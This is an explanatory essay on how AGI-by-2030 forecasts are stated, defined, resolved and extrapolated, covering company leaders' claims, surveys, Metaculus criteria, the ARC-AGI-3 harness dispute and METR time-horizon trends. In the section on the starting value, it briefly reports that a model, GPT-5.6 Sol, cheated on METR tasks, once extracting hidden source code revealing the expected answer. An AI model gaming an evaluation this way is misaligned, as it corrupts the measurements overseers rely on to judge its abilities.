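# Predicting AGI by 2030: how individual forecasts of a date are made and how to evaluate them

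## What people mean when they predict AGI for 2030

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI system that can do most or all intellectual work at least as well as people. A system that could take over an accountant's job one month and a patent lawyer's the next would count. The systems on sale in 2026 write software, analyse images and solve hard mathematical problems, but people who follow the field disagree about how far these systems are from AGI. A few think these systems already qualify. Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said in September 2026 "I do think we're there", according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026).

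Most published dates for AGI have not yet passed, and many are close to 2030. In 2025, the blogger jessicata, who collects AI predictions every year on the forum LessWrong, noticed a cluster of people who expected very large effects from AI by 2030. The collection is a convenience sample, as jessicata says, so it cannot show how common such dates are among researchers in general.

A person's *timeline* is their beliefs about when AGI will arrive. It may be a single year or a set of probabilities over many years. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, for example, gave a 75 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2028 and other figures for other years. *Transformative AI*, a different target, is AI that changes the economy or society on the scale of the industrial revolution, whatever its inner abilities. Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’* reported that Dario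 Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, said in November 2026 that both diseases would be "relics of the past" in under a decade. He was predicting when the world would change rather than when a machine with some particular ability would arrive.

A forecast from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, illustrates the remaining terms. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that in February 2026 Metaculus users gave AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50 percent chance by 2033. These are two points on a *forecast distribution*, which gives the probability that AGI arrives in each year and the probability that it never does. The *median year*, by which arrival is as likely as not, is 2033. The *yearly hazard* is the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. The forecast leaves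 a 75 percent chance that AGI has not arrived by 2029 and a 50 percent chance that it has not arrived by 2033. If the hazard *h* is the same in each of the four years between, then (1 − *h*)⁴ = 50/75, and *h* is a little under 10 percent a year.

### The dates on record in late 2026

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind and now also chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, gave his latest date in Mint's profile *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave his to TIME in *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot* (Heath, 2026), for which Heath interviewed the company's leaders. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) repeats the claim.

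Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, posts his predicted dates for AGI on X. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of such forecasts, reproduces one of them and doubts it without giving a date of his own. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports a later one from Musk. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the team that wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025.

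Two surveys are included alongside these individuals. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey of a standing panel of experts. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of published AI researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the survey term for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the table, quotation marks enclose a speaker's own words, and the rest is paraphrase.

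| Speaker | Date of statement | Year or range | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 22 November 2026 | Already here | Superintelligence | El Cronista |
| Elon Musk | 31 August 2026 | By the end of 2027 | "anything digital (that doesn’t require shaping atoms) at a superhuman level" | Marcus |
| Sam Altman | August 2026 | By the end of 2026 | A system that Altman will consider AGI | Infobae, on Heath |
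| Demis Hassabis | Second half of 2026 | In two to three years (2028 or 2029) | A system with the full cognitive range of the human brain | Mint |
| Dario Amodei | 2025 | In two to three years (2027 or 2028) | "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" | jessicata |
| Daniel Kokotajlo and co-authors | April 2025 | About 2028, as a median | An AI that does "any coding tasks that the best AGI company engineer does", faster and more cheaply | jessicata |
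| Gary Marcus | 2 September 2026 | No year; doubts the end of 2027 | The digital work in Musk's August post | Marcus |
| Metaculus users | February 2026 | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 | Four conditions, robotic abilities among them | 80,000 Hours |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | 50% by 2047 | HLMI | 80,000 Hours |
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | 50% by 2050, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Forecasting Research Institute |

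The column of events deserves more attention than the column of years. Altman's forecast relies on his own judgment of what counts as AGI, whereas OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". He also uses other terms loosely. In July 2026, a month before he predicted AGI by New Year, he claimed that the singularity had arrived (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026), though people normally use that word for something well beyond AGI. On 1 December, he spoke of how far expectations of AI will have changed by the end of 2027 (Business Standard, *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'*).

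Musk's two entries are less than three months apart, and he made a third forecast between them. *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (Mehta, 2026) reports that in September he expected AI to outperform humans in all fields by the end of 2027 or 2028. His November post came after an Anthropic researcher announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, made with the AI system Claude. Musk named no model and offered no specific evidence that superintelligence was here. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, replied that cars still cannot drive themselves in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. The two men may well agree on what current systems can do and still disagree on whether superintelligence is here.

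The expert panel's 2050 needs a correction before anyone sets it beside the Metaculus figure. It assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the panel's median answer gave about an 80 percent chance that most of its members will by then agree that AGI exists. Half of 80 is 40, so the panel's chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40 percent than 50, and its unconditional median falls later still. (This is rough, since medians of separate answers do not multiply exactly.)

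### A bare year, a probability and a story

People predict a year for AGI in three ways that sound alike in conversation. They name a year without a probability, give the probability that AGI will arrive by a certain year, or describe a scenario set in a particular year.

Hassabis says AGI is two to three years away but gives no probability. He may mean that AGI is as likely as not by then, that those are the most likely individual years for it to arrive, or that he would be astonished if it hadn't arrived by 2030. In one person's probability distribution, the dates matching these three meanings can be many years apart, and a listener can't tell which meaning he intends.

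Giving a probability of AGI by a certain year removes most of that doubt. In 2025, Shane Legg, another founder of DeepMind, gave a 50 percent chance of AGI within three years. If 2028 ends without AGI, that won't refute his forecast, because he gave a 50 percent chance to that outcome too. It would count more against Critch, who gave a 75 percent chance of AGI by the same year. David Patterson, whose prediction also appears in the collection by jessicata, wrote in 2025 that there was "zero chance" of missing AGI by the end of 2026. At face value, that is a probability of 1, so the forecast would be refuted if AGI did not arrive by then.

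A forecast given as a single year can leave out how uncertain the forecaster is. If asked for a year, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz would pick 2031 as his median, but he adds that he would have no right to be surprised by 2028 or by a long wait.

A forecast that uses a word such as "probably" is more informative than one that gives only a year, but less precise than one that gives a numerical probability. Altman said in 2025 that AGI would "probably get developed during this president's term", which ends in January 2029. Readers can infer that he put the chance above one half, but little else.

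A scenario follows one possible course of events in detail, so its dates may differ from the ones its writers consider most likely. *AI 2027* drew on a forecast that gave superhuman coders only about a 25 percent chance of arriving in 2027, according to 80,000 Hours, although the title suggests that its writers expected AGI that year. jessicata reads the rough median of the April 2025 numbers as 2028. The scenario as a whole can be no more likely than its least likely event, so its probability is at most about 25 percent.

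A forecaster can also accept the early part of a scenario and reject its ending. Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI from an economic perspective, expected *AI 2027* to look about right "based on vibes" until around 2029. But he did not expect American economic growth to pass 15 percent in any year through 2029, or labour force participation to fall by more than half.

Conditional extrapolations belong with the scenarios, although they look more like forecasts. METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own, wrote in 2025 that if the trend of the past six years continued to the end of the decade, AI systems would carry out month-long projects autonomously. This statement doesn't include a probability that the trend will continue. A newspaper that shortens it to "month-long projects by 2030" drops the condition and reports a prediction that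 METR did not make.

### What people do with a date

People make plans based on when they expect AGI. One AI engineer in jessicata's collection believes AGI is two to five years away and concludes that the right move is to start a robotics company now, because the physical world will be the next bottleneck. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, wrote partly in jest that five years would be a lot of time. jessicata takes his follow-up to mean that he would invest more for the long term if he thought he had that long. Safety researchers face a similar choice between theory that may take fifteen years to produce results and methods that work on today's systems.

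Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, invests other people's money based on his views through his hedge fund, Situational Awareness. AzerNEWS's *Elon Musk predicts humanoid robots will surpass human capabilities* reports that he told the fund's investors in a letter that robots run by AI could be mining gold from asteroids within the first few years of the 2030s. He listed the *Mona Lisa* among the best long-term holdings, presumably because robots can bring back more gold but nobody can mine a second *Mona Lisa*. Musk answered that Aschenbrenner was right about superintelligence and robots but that the precise timing of investment decisions was extremely important. Musk has a point, since an investor who sells gold in 2027 on this reasoning may lose a good deal of money if the robots don't arrive until 2050.

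Companies have also written the arrival of AGI into contracts. OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft were once set to end when OpenAI was found to have reached AGI. According to Tech Trenches, the two companies rewrote the deal in April 2026 so that the payments run through 2030 regardless of technological progress.

Many of these decisions depend more on the chance that AGI arrives by a particular date than on the median year. For example, a student who starts a five-year doctorate in late 2026 may want to know the chance that AGI arrives before she finishes in 2031. The Metaculus figures, with the hazard of just under 10 percent a year, give about 39 percent. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed gave a 25 percent chance of HLMI by the early 2030s, so their figure for 2031 is somewhere near 25 percent. The two groups' medians, 2033 and 2047, are fourteen years apart,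 but their chances for 2031 differ by perhaps fifteen percentage points. The comparison is slightly inexact because the two events are not identical. If a 25 percent chance is enough to change her mind, she doesn't need to decide which group is right.

Governments, by contrast, can prepare for several futures at once. In a study for the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise policymakers to stop optimising around a single estimated date and to plan for plausible and serious contingencies, as defence ministries do. They recommend changing plans in response to developments that officials can observe. For example, if AI systems complete multiweek software projects on their own or automate more than half of AI research, planners should revise the assumptions behind the longer timelines. They also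 think investment in innovation should go ahead whatever anyone believes about the date.

This is sensible advice for a ministry, but the date still matters. Sarma and colleagues concede that if the forecasters who expect AGI within one to four years are right, governments would have to do much of the preparation far faster, or it may come too late. A person with one career and one pension can also hedge far less than a state can.

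### From evidence to a stated year

A forecaster makes several choices in getting from the evidence to a year, and each can change the result. They choose which event to forecast, who will judge whether it has happened, and whether to rely on a trend or their own judgement. They also consider what might slow progress. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected in 2025 that the length of tasks AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate would double about every 170 days for the next two years, reaching two weeks around the start of 2028. The trend is less useful for estimating how far two-week tasks are from AGI.

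A forecaster starts with a spread of probabilities over possible years and has to reduce it to one year if people ask for one. The wording of the question, the speaker's habits and the choice of whom to ask all affect the answer. Forecasters also revise their estimates as new evidence arrives. Hassabis gave 2029 or 2030 in May 2026, according to NDTV, and later changed his estimate to two to three years.

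Once the outcome is known, a reader can grade the forecast's stated probabilities with a scoring formula. Until then, the reader can judge the forecast only by the short-term claims made alongside the date, the forecaster's record on other questions (if that record carries over to a question like this one), and what the forecaster is willing to bet on it. Marcus says he twice offered Musk a million-dollar bet against Musk's predictions and got no response either time.

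## Which event the date refers to, and who decides that it has happened

People can judge a prediction of AGI by 2030 only if they can tell, at the end of 2030, whether AGI exists. Suppose that by then AI systems do most office work but can't repair a boiler. A forecaster who defined AGI as AI that does most office work would be right, and one who defined it as AI that does all work would be wrong. A forecaster who never specified the work could claim success or insist that AGI is still to come.

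*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that this kind of vagueness helps sustain investment because nobody can yet check the promise. That may explain some of the vaguer statements by company leaders. But forecasters with nothing to sell have tried hard to define the event precisely, and their definitions describe very different events.

### Two survey questions with answers 69 years apart

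*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2023 survey asked about human-level AI in two ways. Some respondents estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task "better and more cheaply" than people. Others estimated when *full automation of labour* would arrive, meaning that engineers could build machines to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The researchers told both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage.

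In aggregate, the 1,714 people who forecast a date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2047, while the 774 who forecast a date for full automation of labour gave it a 50 percent chance only by 2116.

These answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every occupation too. Full automation should therefore be possible no later than HLMI. In probabilities, for any year *t*,

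P(full automation by *t*) ≥ P(HLMI by *t*).

If the chance of HLMI by 2047 is 50 percent, the chance of full automation by 2047 must be at least 50 percent. Earlier surveys also put full automation later than HLMI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that researchers surveyed in 2016 put full automation 122 years away and HLMI 45 years away. In 2022 the median dates were 2164 for full automation and 2060 for HLMI.

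Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several possible ones. They asked only the HLMI group to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The other group first had to date the automation of four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and name a job that would be among the last to go, which may have brought difficult cases to mind. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. Or they may have assumed that employers must actually adopt the machines, although the wording excluded this.

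The question is easy to misread in this way. In their RAND study, Sarma and colleagues say that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability, a reading that the survey's instructions ruled out. At one point they also describe the survey's HLMI using a milder definition from older work, which only requires machines to carry out most professions as well as a typical human.

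The survey also contains a smaller inconsistency of this kind. Respondents expected a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, to be solved in 27 years, in 2050, but machines that could do every task by 2047 would have to be able to solve it by then. Anyone who cites 2047 as the researchers' date for AGI should also cite 2116, since the survey gives no reason to think that respondents understood one question better than the other.

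### The small print of two Metaculus questions

Every question on Metaculus has written *resolution criteria*, the conditions for deciding whether the event has happened. The site has two well-known questions about AGI. The one with criteria that are easier to meet now refers to "weakly general AI", but was originally titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. The harder one, about the "first general AI system", produced the median of 2033 quoted earlier. Manifold, another forecasting site, has copied the harder question and its criteria as *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

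| Ability | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner silver prize, by convincing judges that they are typing to a person | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio files, in which the judges try to expose the machine |
| Answering questions | Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, sentences whose pronouns take common sense to interpret | Score at least 75% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge, and 90% on average |
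| Mathematics or code | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming test, at the first attempt |
| Action | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car with robotic hardware, by following instructions written for people |

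In both cases one unified system must do everything, so four specialised programs joined together don't qualify. The system should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam problem, for example, or report on its progress during the game.

A developer can settle the easier question by demonstrating such a system, or merely by making what Metaculus calls a "confident credible statement" that an existing system would pass. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote on it. The official date is the day the system's abilities first became public, even if the vote comes much later, so people could still be forecasting the event after it has happened.

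Precise criteria have drawbacks. A typical graduate can easily do everything on the easier list, and a system could do it all without being able to hold down a job. Sarma and colleagues suspect that such narrow targets lead to earlier dates on forecasting sites than in surveys with broader definitions. Some criteria are also strict in ways that have little to do with intelligence. For example, a system whose training data included eleven SAT exams would fail the easier list however well it did mathematics.

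### Einstein's physics and the power-weighted job

Hassabis proposed a very different test in 2025. In remarks that jessicata collected, he says that a system should invent its own scientific hypotheses, not just prove existing ones. For example, it might pose a conjecture as important as the Riemann hypothesis, or derive relativity from the information Einstein had. He estimated that this was three to five years away.

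The test's advantage is that a model trained only on text from before 1905, when Einstein published, can't pass by remembering the answer. But there is far less of that text than of modern text, so a failure might reflect a shortage of training data rather than a lack of ability. The test is also an odd standard for general intelligence, because almost no human could meet it, and a system that never came close to discovering relativity might still be able to do every accountant's job.

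Critch defines AGI as AI that can take over "the power-weighted majority of human jobs" at a lower cost than the people who hold them. He adds that it must do so "at runtime", which presumably means that the cost of running the system counts but the cost of developing it does not. *Power-weighted* means that a job counts for more if the person who holds it has more power. In an economy of 100 jobs where ten executives and officials hold 60 percent of the power, a system that could replace only those ten would be AGI by this definition, but one that could replace only the other ninety would not. Critch gives a 75 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2028, but nobody can score that forecast without first deciding how much power goes with each job.

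### GPT-6 Astra and the claim that AGI is here

Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there" in September 2026, the month OpenAI began to release its model GPT-6 Astra. Much of the argument that followed concerned ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize, which runs the test, tried them on about 500 members of the public and published the new model's results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

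Astra's best score was either 62.7 percent or 99.9 percent, depending on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test. With the Standard harness, used for every company's models, a model keeps only the notes it selects between moves. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra also kept its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations, using features OpenAI had built for the purpose. This raised the score by at least 35 percentage points at every level of reasoning effort ARC Prize tried.

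OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level with the official set-up. With the two settings switched on, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels. The company has a reasonable case, because a person playing the game remembers what she was thinking a moment ago, and it seems fair to let a machine do the same. But a comparison between models needs the same conditions for each. The news site TNW points out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that many outlets, itself included, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although Sol had used the Standard harness. With that harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, which is still a very large improvement on Sol.

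In OpenAI's announcement, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calls Astra the best model that the organisation has ever tested. But the organisation also wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and TNW quotes ARC Prize's co-founder Mike Knoop as writing that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". These statements are consistent because ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". The games in its test have fixed rules and definite goals, so mastering them shows only part of that ability. ARC Prize had warned when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

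The test is more useful as evidence against Brockman's claim. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, where Astra still fell well short. Anyone who agrees has a reason to doubt the claim, regardless of the higher score.

In the same month, Gary Marcus published doubts about a harder target, Musk's forecast that AI would do everything digital by the end of 2027. Marcus could be right and Brockman could still be right about AGI, since AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it only has to cover most economically valuable work.

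### Astra measured against the six definitions

Astra doesn't clearly meet any of the six definitions described above. It doesn't meet the definitions of HLMI or full automation of labour, and no one has shown that it meets the criteria of the harder Metaculus question. There isn't enough evidence to tell whether it meets the other three.

HLMI and full automation refer to machines in general, so Astra wouldn't have to do everything alone. One company's robot and another's language model could share the work. But because the definitions cover "every task" and "all occupations", a single exception is enough to show that they haven't been met. LeCun gave Musk one such exception, driving in all conditions. The definitions concern what is feasible, so they might still be met if a determined company could build such a driver soon, but several have been trying for years, which makes this less plausible.

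Astra also does not clearly meet the "more cheaply" requirement, even in the games where it beats most people. With the Provider Adapter harness, it needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96 percent of levels. But its 99.9 percent run cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per game attempted and another $5 per game completed, so $18,817 would have paid for more than a thousand completed games, far more than the benchmark contains.

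Astra would probably handle the pronouns and the SAT problems in the easier Metaculus question. OpenAI would still have to show that Astra's training data contained fewer than ten SAT exams, which may be impossible for a model trained on much of the internet. Astra learned the ARC games quickly, which suggests it might also learn *Montezuma's Revenge*, but the ARC games wait for the player to move, while the Atari game requires quick reactions. Someone would also have to stage the Turing test. Alternatively, OpenAI could announce with confidence that Astra meets all four conditions. Brockman's remark isn't such an announcement, because he was talking about AGI and not about Metaculus's list.

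The harder question requires a robot to build a model car, and a score in an on-screen game cannot substitute for that. The long conversation may also be an obstacle. In October 2025, forecasters on a separate Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), expected the first success in May 2029.

Astra can't take the Einstein test because its training data covers Einstein's work. It could still attempt Hassabis's alternative, which is to come up with a new conjecture of the first rank. Recent successes in mathematics are impressive but don't meet that standard, because Hassabis asked for more than proofs of existing conjectures. For example, OpenAI credits Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, but people had posed that problem long before.

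In the last case, Critch's, nobody has run the experiment that would show whether Astra *could* replace the holders of most of the world's power, and the weights are also missing.

### Four ways to settle a forecast

The simplest way to settle a forecast is a fixed test with a pass mark. Anybody can look up the result, and the forecaster can't move the mark afterwards. But companies train their systems with such tests in view, and a test can stop measuring what its designers intended. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-3 scored about 43 percent on MMLU when the test came out in 2020, and that GPT-4 reached 86.4 percent by 2023, close to human experts. Other researchers then hid some of the multiple-choice options and found that GPT-4 could guess the missing ones 57 percent of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the questions before. A high mark may therefore reflect ability,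 memory or both. As the two ARC scores show, the result can also depend on the software around the model.

A named judge can rule on cases that the question's writer did not foresee. In one bet from jessicata's collection, Michael Druggan and another X user bet $1,000 on whether a third user, @littmath, will say at the end of 2030 that AI has produced any interesting mathematical research. Neither bettor can declare himself the winner. Altman's forecast lacks this protection because he judges it himself, and he also runs the company that would build the system. Even an impartial judge can lose interest, become unavailable or change his mind about what counts as interesting.

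An expert panel depends less on any one person's judgment. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panellists whether most of them will one day agree that AGI exists. But a panel can also split. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI. They compare the field to a young science whose practitioners don't yet share standards of evidence. If 49 percent of a panel agree that AGI exists, replacing a few members could create a majority. The vote also dates the experts' agreement, which may come years after AGI is built.

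Economic data are harder to dispute, and they measure what many people care about. Their main weakness is that they arrive late. According to the history that Sarma and colleagues cite, productivity gains across American manufacturing followed two to four decades after factories adopted electricity. AI may spread faster, since ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Still, a capability can exist in a laboratory long before businesses use it widely, and it can take longer still to show up in national statistics. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. In that case, anyone who used employment figures to grade the computer scientist's forecast in 2031 would probably mark it wrong.

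For a date near 2030, the best available method is probably the one Metaculus uses, which applies written conditions to ordinary cases and leaves disputed ones to a small jury. It would be better if someone other than the question's author chose the jury.

### Do uneven abilities make the date meaningless?

Some researchers think that no choice of test or judge will help, because there is no single event to date. AI systems are far better at some things than at others. A system may write software like an expert but fail at simple physical reasoning. On this view, AI systems may never cross a single line into general intelligence. If their abilities don't improve together, no single scale can measure their progress, and people don't agree on how to combine the separate scales.

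jessicata met the problem when grading Musk's 2024 forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year. The verdict was "mostly false", with a note that uneven capabilities made the forecast difficult to evaluate.

Sarma and colleagues reply that a demanding definition is still valid despite the objection. If AGI means performing *all* tasks at the level of a human expert, then uneven progress means that machines have not yet reached that level on every task. They concede that progress toward AGI is hard to interpret, because a system that beats people in 80 percent of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on which domains are left.

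The reply is correct, but it defends only definitions that contain "all" or "every", such as HLMI. OpenAI's "most economically valuable work" and Critch's majority of jobs still need someone to decide how much each kind of work counts. Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, whose work Sarma and colleagues describe, tried to make such a choice explicit by dividing human cognition into ten domains and giving each system a total score. GPT-4 received 27 percent and GPT-5 57 percent, with serious weaknesses in long-term memory. Another team could choose or weight the domains differently and get different totals.

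A demanding definition also makes the date depend on the slowest task. If machines match human experts at each task *i* in year *T*ᵢ, then AGI arrives in the latest of those years, max(*T*₁, …, *T*ₙ). Suppose there are 100 equally important tasks, and machines master 95 of them by 2030, four more by 2040 and the last in 2070. AGI arrives in 2070 if it means mastering every task, but by 2030 if it means mastering most of them. Under the stricter definition, AGI would still be forty years away in 2030, even though machines could already do the whole job of an accountant whose tasks were all among the first 95.

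## How trends and limits on growth are turned into a date

Most dates that come with a calculation depend on a few choices. The forecaster picks something measurable that has been growing, such as computing power or the length of the tasks AI systems can complete. She estimates how fast it grows, decides how large it has to be for AGI, and solves for the year. If the quantity doubles at a steady pace, then

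date = start + doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current value).

The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining. A quantity that has to grow eightfold needs three doublings. If each doubling takes six months, that is a year and a half.

### From sixteen hours to a work-year

Many recent forecasts use METR's *time horizon*. METR pays skilled professionals to complete self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then tries each task six times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers fit a logistic curve that relates the agent's success to the time people needed. A simple way to write such a curve is

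P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵇ),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50 percent time horizon and *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the agent succeeds half the time. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and agents usually finish the ones they can do several times faster than people.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. It also reported that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) used the same formula for its conditional extrapolation, which reached month-long projects by the end of the decade. A work-month of 167 hours is 6.5 doublings above 110 minutes, which would take a little under four years at seven months per doubling.

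By March 2026 the 50 percent horizon had reached at least 16 hours with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose 80 percent horizon was 3.1 hours. Recent growth has also been faster, with a doubling time of four months according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

If AGI requires a horizon of one work-year, or 2,000 hours, a horizon of 16 hours has to grow by a factor of 125, which is about seven doublings (log₂(125) ≈ 6.97). Seven doublings take 28 months at four months each, or 49 months at seven months each. A horizon of 3.1 hours has to grow by a factor of 645, which is 9.33 doublings.

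| Horizon in March 2026 | Doublings to 2,000 hours | Date if it doubles every 4 months | Date if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (50% success) | 6.97 | July 2028 | April 2030 |
| 3.1 hours (80% success) | 9.33 | April 2029 | August 2031 |

The doubling time moves the date most. Changing it from four months to seven adds 21 months in the first row and 28 in the second, while changing the success rate adds 9 or 17, depending on the doubling time. Replacing the work-year with a work-month would bring the date forward by 14 or 25 months. With a four-month doubling time, the threshold or the starting value would have to be wrong by a factor of about 37 to move the date by the same 21 months.

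The success rate could matter more than the table suggests. The two March figures imply that *b* is about 0.85, and on that curve the model would succeed 99 percent of the time only on tasks that take a person about four minutes or less. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons, because measuring them accurately would take many more tasks. But someone who thinks AGI should be that reliable has to start almost eight doublings further back.

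### How solid the starting value is

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set it introduced in January (METR, 2026) take a person eight hours or longer, so few tasks remain to test a model that completes most of those. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a best estimate of about 12 hours for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, so two forecasters who started from opposite ends would get dates 15 months apart with a four-month doubling time and 25 months apart with a seven-month one.

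Other known errors are smaller. METR's estimates of how long tasks take people are noisy, which probably inflates the 50 percent horizons of the best models. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) suggests that a correction might lower these horizons by about 30 percent, though anything from 0 to 60 percent is possible. A 30 percent cut delays the date by two to four months.

Cheating is harder to correct for. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated.

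The writer Ramez Naam proposes a much larger correction in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He uses data from OpenAI and Google on what agents accomplish in the companies' own research. He estimates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and about 9 minutes at Google. The horizons that people extrapolate from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap is expected, because METR times people who are new to a project, and an insider might be up to ten times as fast.

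A horizon of 16 minutes in October 2026 would have to double 12.9 times to reach a work-year. That would happen in early 2031 if each doubling takes four months and in spring 2034 if each takes seven. Naam accepts that steady doubling closes even a hundredfold gap after about seven doublings. His more serious claim is that the horizon for real work is also growing more slowly.

OpenAI's figures partly support him. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October its agents' success rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. If we treat the tasks in these two groups as taking three and six hours, a logistic curve through each month's figures gives a 50 percent horizon of about 54 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in October. It therefore doubled about every five months, which is not far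 from METR's recent trend. But the same curves give an 80 percent horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 17 in October, which is much slower growth.

These estimates are rough because each curve has only two points, the 80 percent values lie well outside the range of those points, and researchers may hand over harder tasks as the agents improve. Still, they suggest that a forecaster who requires reliability may need a longer doubling time as well as a lower starting value. METR, by contrast, finds very similar trends at 50 and 80 percent on its own tasks.

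### Will the doubling time stay the same?

METR uses an exponential curve because it fits the data best. For models released up to March 2025, a straight line and a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a definite date, both fit much worse. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. But the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so the data don't rule out growth levelling off next year.

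The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, supports the shorter doubling time. According to Naam, five points on the index correspond to about one doubling of the 80 percent horizon. The index has been rising by about 15 points a year, which gives three doublings a year, or one every four months. This is weaker support than an independent trend would be, because the five-point rule comes from METR's own results.

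*AI 2027* drew on a forecast in which growth might speed up. In one version, each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before. The blogger titotal attacked this curve in a long critique in 2025. If the first doubling takes *T* months, then infinitely many doublings take

*T* + 0.9*T* + 0.81*T* + … = 10*T*.

With *T* at four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, in July 2029, whatever threshold the forecaster picks. The starting value also loses most of its effect on the date. In the worked example, this curve moves the date from July 2028 to December 2027. titotal objected that the forecasters had given little evidence for such a curve and that it fit past data badly.

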